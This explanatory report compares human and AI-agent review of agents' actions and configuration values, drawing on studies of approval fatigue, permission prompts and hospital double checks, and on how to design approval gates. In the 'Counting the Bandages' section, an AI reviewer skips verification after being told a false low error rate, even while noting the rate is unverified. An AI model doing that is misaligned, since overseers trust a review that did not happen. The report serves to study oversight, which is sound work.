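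A fair comparison also requires that the agent and the person see the same evidence. In a well-designed check, the agent receives the policy and the field's documentation, while a person often sees only a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A reviewer is much more likely to catch a mistake when the prompt says "delete every backup older than 30 hours" than when it says "set retention to 30".

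### People and agents on the same cases

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people and agents on the same silent configuration errors. The closest comparisons concern dangerous commands, actions that go beyond a user's request, and bugs in code.

Anthropic spent several months testing its automatic checker before making it the default in Claude Code. According to the website Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the checker stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

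The gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference, but the company was testing its own product, and these figures don't include false alarms. The checker also judges whether something is dangerous, not whether a number such as 30 is correct. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through prompts. That may be right, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

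Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both missed overreach and false alarms. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model that had judged the same actions in advance, flagged all seven excessive actions but also three of the eleven necessary ones (27%). It therefore missed fewer excessive actions than the participants did but raised more false alarms. The model's rates are very rough because it gave only one verdict on each of the 18 actions.

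*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent review of program code, using 1,000 changes to open-source software that had each introduced a known bug. The researchers chose half of the bugs from those that reviewers had found before the change was accepted and half from those that reviewers had missed, so the human score of 50% does not measure human ability. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, and the agent and the reviewers together would have caught 82.1%.

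Using Claude Opus 5, the agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, so it would have been a useful second reviewer. People would have been useful to it as well, because it missed 20.4% of the bugs they had caught. It missed a larger share, 35.8%, of the bugs that people had also missed, which suggests that some bugs are hard for both. The collection doesn't include bugs that nobody ever found. Yang and colleagues didn't count false alarms, and they warn that results may differ for configuration-heavy code.

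People and models also comment on different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about 179 code changes, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. These were suggestions for better code, and most did not concern incorrect values.

### What repetition does to human reviewers

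Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Researchers can look for it in code review over months instead of hours. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. They wrote 11,429 reviews in total over seven months of 2025.

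The overall approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. When the researchers grouped the reviews by experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same repositories, so the rise wasn't simply due to reviewers becoming more lenient. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either.

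Another possible explanation for the rise in approval rates is that the agents' code improved. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether their code got better. They lean towards habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to comment on when a change is good. Settling the question would require testing reviewers with planted errors or recording which approved changes later turned out to be faulty.

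Other evidence is mixed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step.

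An eye-tracking experiment found no sign that people skim code when they think AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review human-written code, with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers read the labelled passages just as thoroughly and spent more time on them, up to 60% more where the code was complex. The session lasted an hour, so it couldn't show how reviewers behave after months of approving code, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the planted faults the reviewers found.

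Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and argues that sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe. This result comes from a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one, down to a minimum of 20%:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of reviews so far. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent. When the software sent all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. When it sent only the 64% that it rated riskiest, 42% did. The direction of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody fitted the curve to real people. The decline in Anthropic's test is real evidence of fatigue,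 though it doesn't show where the best number of approvals lies.

Turan also measured how far reviewers agree about which of the 125 actions are risky, and found a kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0.5 if reviewers agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would produce 40% agreement. The value of 0.52 is often described as moderate agreement, but these reviewers were a language model playing three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict), so it is little evidence of how much people would agree. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines AI-written code for setting up cloud infrastructure, and its three human raters agreed less, with a kappa of 0.39 for whether the code was plausible and 0.06, close to chance, for its relevance to security. Such disagreement matters most when a company decides which settings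 are critical. It matters less when reviewers check a value, because once the policy and the unit are known, 720 is right however cautious the reviewer is.

### Two-person rules and double checks in hospitals

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out a dangerous action. Many banks apply one to large payments. The rule makes it harder for one person to act alone, but it catches honest mistakes only if the second person checks the action rather than simply agreeing to it.

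Hospitals have studied double-checking more closely than most organisations, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Like a critical configuration value, a dose has a number, a unit and a target, and a wrong one may cause no immediate alarm. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by asking, "Five millilitres, right?"

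In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of those and an independent check on only 1.0% (36 doses). The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Mandatory double-checking had no significant association with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a ratio below 1 means fewer errors. When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Choosing to check may make nurses more attentive, but careful nurses may also choose to check more often, and an observational study can't separate these effects. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

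The study is evidence against primed checks but not against second checks in general, because it included only 36 independent ones, too few to judge. The wider literature adds little. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three reported a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether staff followed the rule. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that independent checks still have a place if hospitals use them judiciously. That seems fair, since researchers have barely tested them.

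A signature on a form doesn't prove that a useful check took place. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

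The usual approval prompt for an agent's action is a primed check by design, because it shows the proposed value and asks for a yes or no. Software can easily hide the first answer from the person checking it, which hospitals find difficult. For the retention setting, the gate could show a person the policy and the field's documentation, ask for a value and unit, and reveal the agents' answer only afterwards. Working out the value this way takes longer than clicking to approve, but an approval click may add very little protection against errors.

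### When an agent decides how hard to look

Agents don't tire as people do, but they may still skip checks. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, a study of 540 agent sessions. In most of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a one-page brief with nine figures from company filings. Some briefs contained a planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up each figure in the original filing.

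Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours of lost time. A full check of nine lookups took 9 × 3 = 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

In one experiment, the reviewer learned the true error rate before each of 120 reviews. In 96% of them, it looked up either every figure or none. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews when 2% of briefs were wrong, and always checked everything when 10% or more were wrong. This mostly follows the arithmetic in its instructions, but it neglects the option of checking only some figures. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

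Lijo then gave the reviewer instructions that said the drafts were wrong 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs did when the reviewer knew the true rate. In another 40 reviews, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified. In 26 of these, it noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

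In these experiments, errors got through because the reviewer didn't open the lines that would have exposed them. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did open such a line. However, comparing a number with its source is easier than interpreting a policy, and the study covers only one model. The study also can't measure how many errors the reviewer misses when errors are rare, because the 2% condition contained no wrong drafts and the 5% condition contained one.

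A gate should require the checker to open both the policy and the documentation for the field, and it can refuse any approval if the log doesn't show that the checker did so. It should also withhold the proposer's track record, since a sentence such as "this agent is almost always right" might have the same effect as the false 3%. When operators decide which settings to check, they can compare the time a check takes with the time an error would lose. If a check takes 10 minutes and a lost database sets them back 1,000 hours, checking saves time on average when more than one value in 6,000 is wrong.

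### Speed, intent and responsibility

Most of the time a human review takes is spent waiting in a queue. The best agent in the study by Yang and colleagues took an average of 9.8 minutes to review a code change, at a cost of $2.97. A careful person takes about as long to check one value. But in the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a human review grew from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. The policy can change during such a wait, so a human approval needs an atomic guard as much as an agent's does.

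Human reviewers' clearest advantage over agents is knowing what an organisation wants but hasn't written down. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on a large company's private code, agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in that code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in open-source projects, and finding many of the others required knowledge of the project. For example, a database administrator might know that the auditors visit every spring and ask for old backups, even if no policy mentions it.

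*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows how much a human reviewer's knowledge can matter. It documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs, which is built from AI agents. A person noticed about 70% of them by looking at the system's output, while more than 4,000 automated tests mostly kept passing. This is one system with one human operator, and the count excludes failures that nobody noticed. The person also noticed the failures only after the harm had begun, 13 hours to 60 days later. A gate can use the same knowledge earlier if it presents the person with a specific question, such as "Will anyone need a backup from last week?", instead of a number to approve.

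People also remain responsible, because an agent can't answer for a lost database. But naming someone as responsible doesn't make that person's check effective. Yan tested three ways of approving actions. Participants blocked between about 40% and 60% of the excessive actions and reported a similarly high sense of control with all three methods. A manager who signs off every retention period may likewise feel in control even if nobody has examined the settings.

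People and agents can also share errors. A person who relies on the engineer's note with the wrong unit will approve 30 for the same reason as the agents. Someone who has only seen retention periods in days may also approve it. A human reviewer reasons differently from an AI model but still depends on the same source unless they open a different document.

### Ways of dividing the work

A company can have people review only the values its agents disagree on, review every critical value, or audit a random sample of the values the agents agree on. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals a year, the proposer gets 200 values wrong, and the checker approves 20 of those. The agents agree on 9,330 values and disagree on 670. The table assumes that a person needs 6.4 minutes for each value, the time Westbrook and colleagues measured for a double check.

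| Arrangement | Values a person checks | Hours a year | Errors under agreement that a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides disagreements | 670 | 71 | 0 of 20 |
| Person checks every critical value | 10,000 | 1,067 | 20 of 20 |
| Person audits 5% of agreed values | 467 | 50 | 1 of 20 on average |

Sending people only the disagreements focuses their time where errors are common. In the example, 27% of the disputed values are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the agreed ones. This approach doesn't catch a wrong value that both agents accept, such as 30.

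It can also discard a correct objection, because a person may overrule the checker. Another 44 people in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that the model had flagged. These included all seven excessive actions, but people approved them 46.1% of the time. They blocked 53.9%, compared with 59.6% for the people who had to approve every action, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. If people overruled a configuration checker as often, 83 of the 180 wrong values it had caught would take effect, about four times as many as the 20 it missed.

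That estimate is probably too pessimistic for an engineer dealing with a database. Yan's participants worked outside the software industry and nothing real was at stake. Some of the excessive actions also looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% of this group allowed. The prompts gave no reason for the model's objection. A gate should show both values with their sources and consequences, in this case "30 hours keeps backups for just over a day; 720 hours keeps them for 30 days". The person should have to cite something that answers the objection before approving 30 hours.

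People must check every critical value to see all the errors the agents agree on before they take effect. How many of those errors they catch depends on how they check. If they caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, about 17 of the 20 would still get through. If they worked out each value without seeing the agents' answer and caught 80%, four would get through. But 10,000 values a year is about 40 every working day, and people with that workload are likely to start approving values without checking them. Reviewing every value therefore suits a short list of settings that rarely change and can do irreversible harm, such as the retention period of the main customer database.

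*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is weak evidence against limiting second checks to a short list. Units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked all drugs. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. If short lists caused the errors, units with no second check should have reported even more. Units with many errors may have introduced the high-risk checks in response, or may record errors more carefully.

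Random audits of agreed values prevent few errors. A 5% audit has a 5% chance of including any given error that the agents agreed on. The chance that it includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and if the auditor recognises only half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one falls to 40%. Audits are mainly useful for measuring how often the agents agree on a wrong value. Lijo gives a standard rule for the number of checks this requires. An auditor who checks about 3/*q* values and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the share of wrong values is below *q*. For a *q* of 0.25%, that is 1,200 checks.

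Finding one error can also expose others. If an auditor finds a mistaken 30 in a field that counts hours, the operators can search every other setting measured in hours and may find several of the remaining errors in an afternoon. The audit has to happen before an error does harm, so for settings that delete data, the gate should select the sample before the write or delay the deletion until the audit is over.

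For settings that change often, it makes sense to have people resolve the agents' disagreements and audit a random sample of the values the agents agree on. In the example, this takes about 121 hours a year. The auditors should work out each value without seeing the agents' answer, and the operators should plant some errors among the values to be audited. Without planted errors, an audit that finds nothing could mean either that the agents are reliable or that the auditors have stopped checking.
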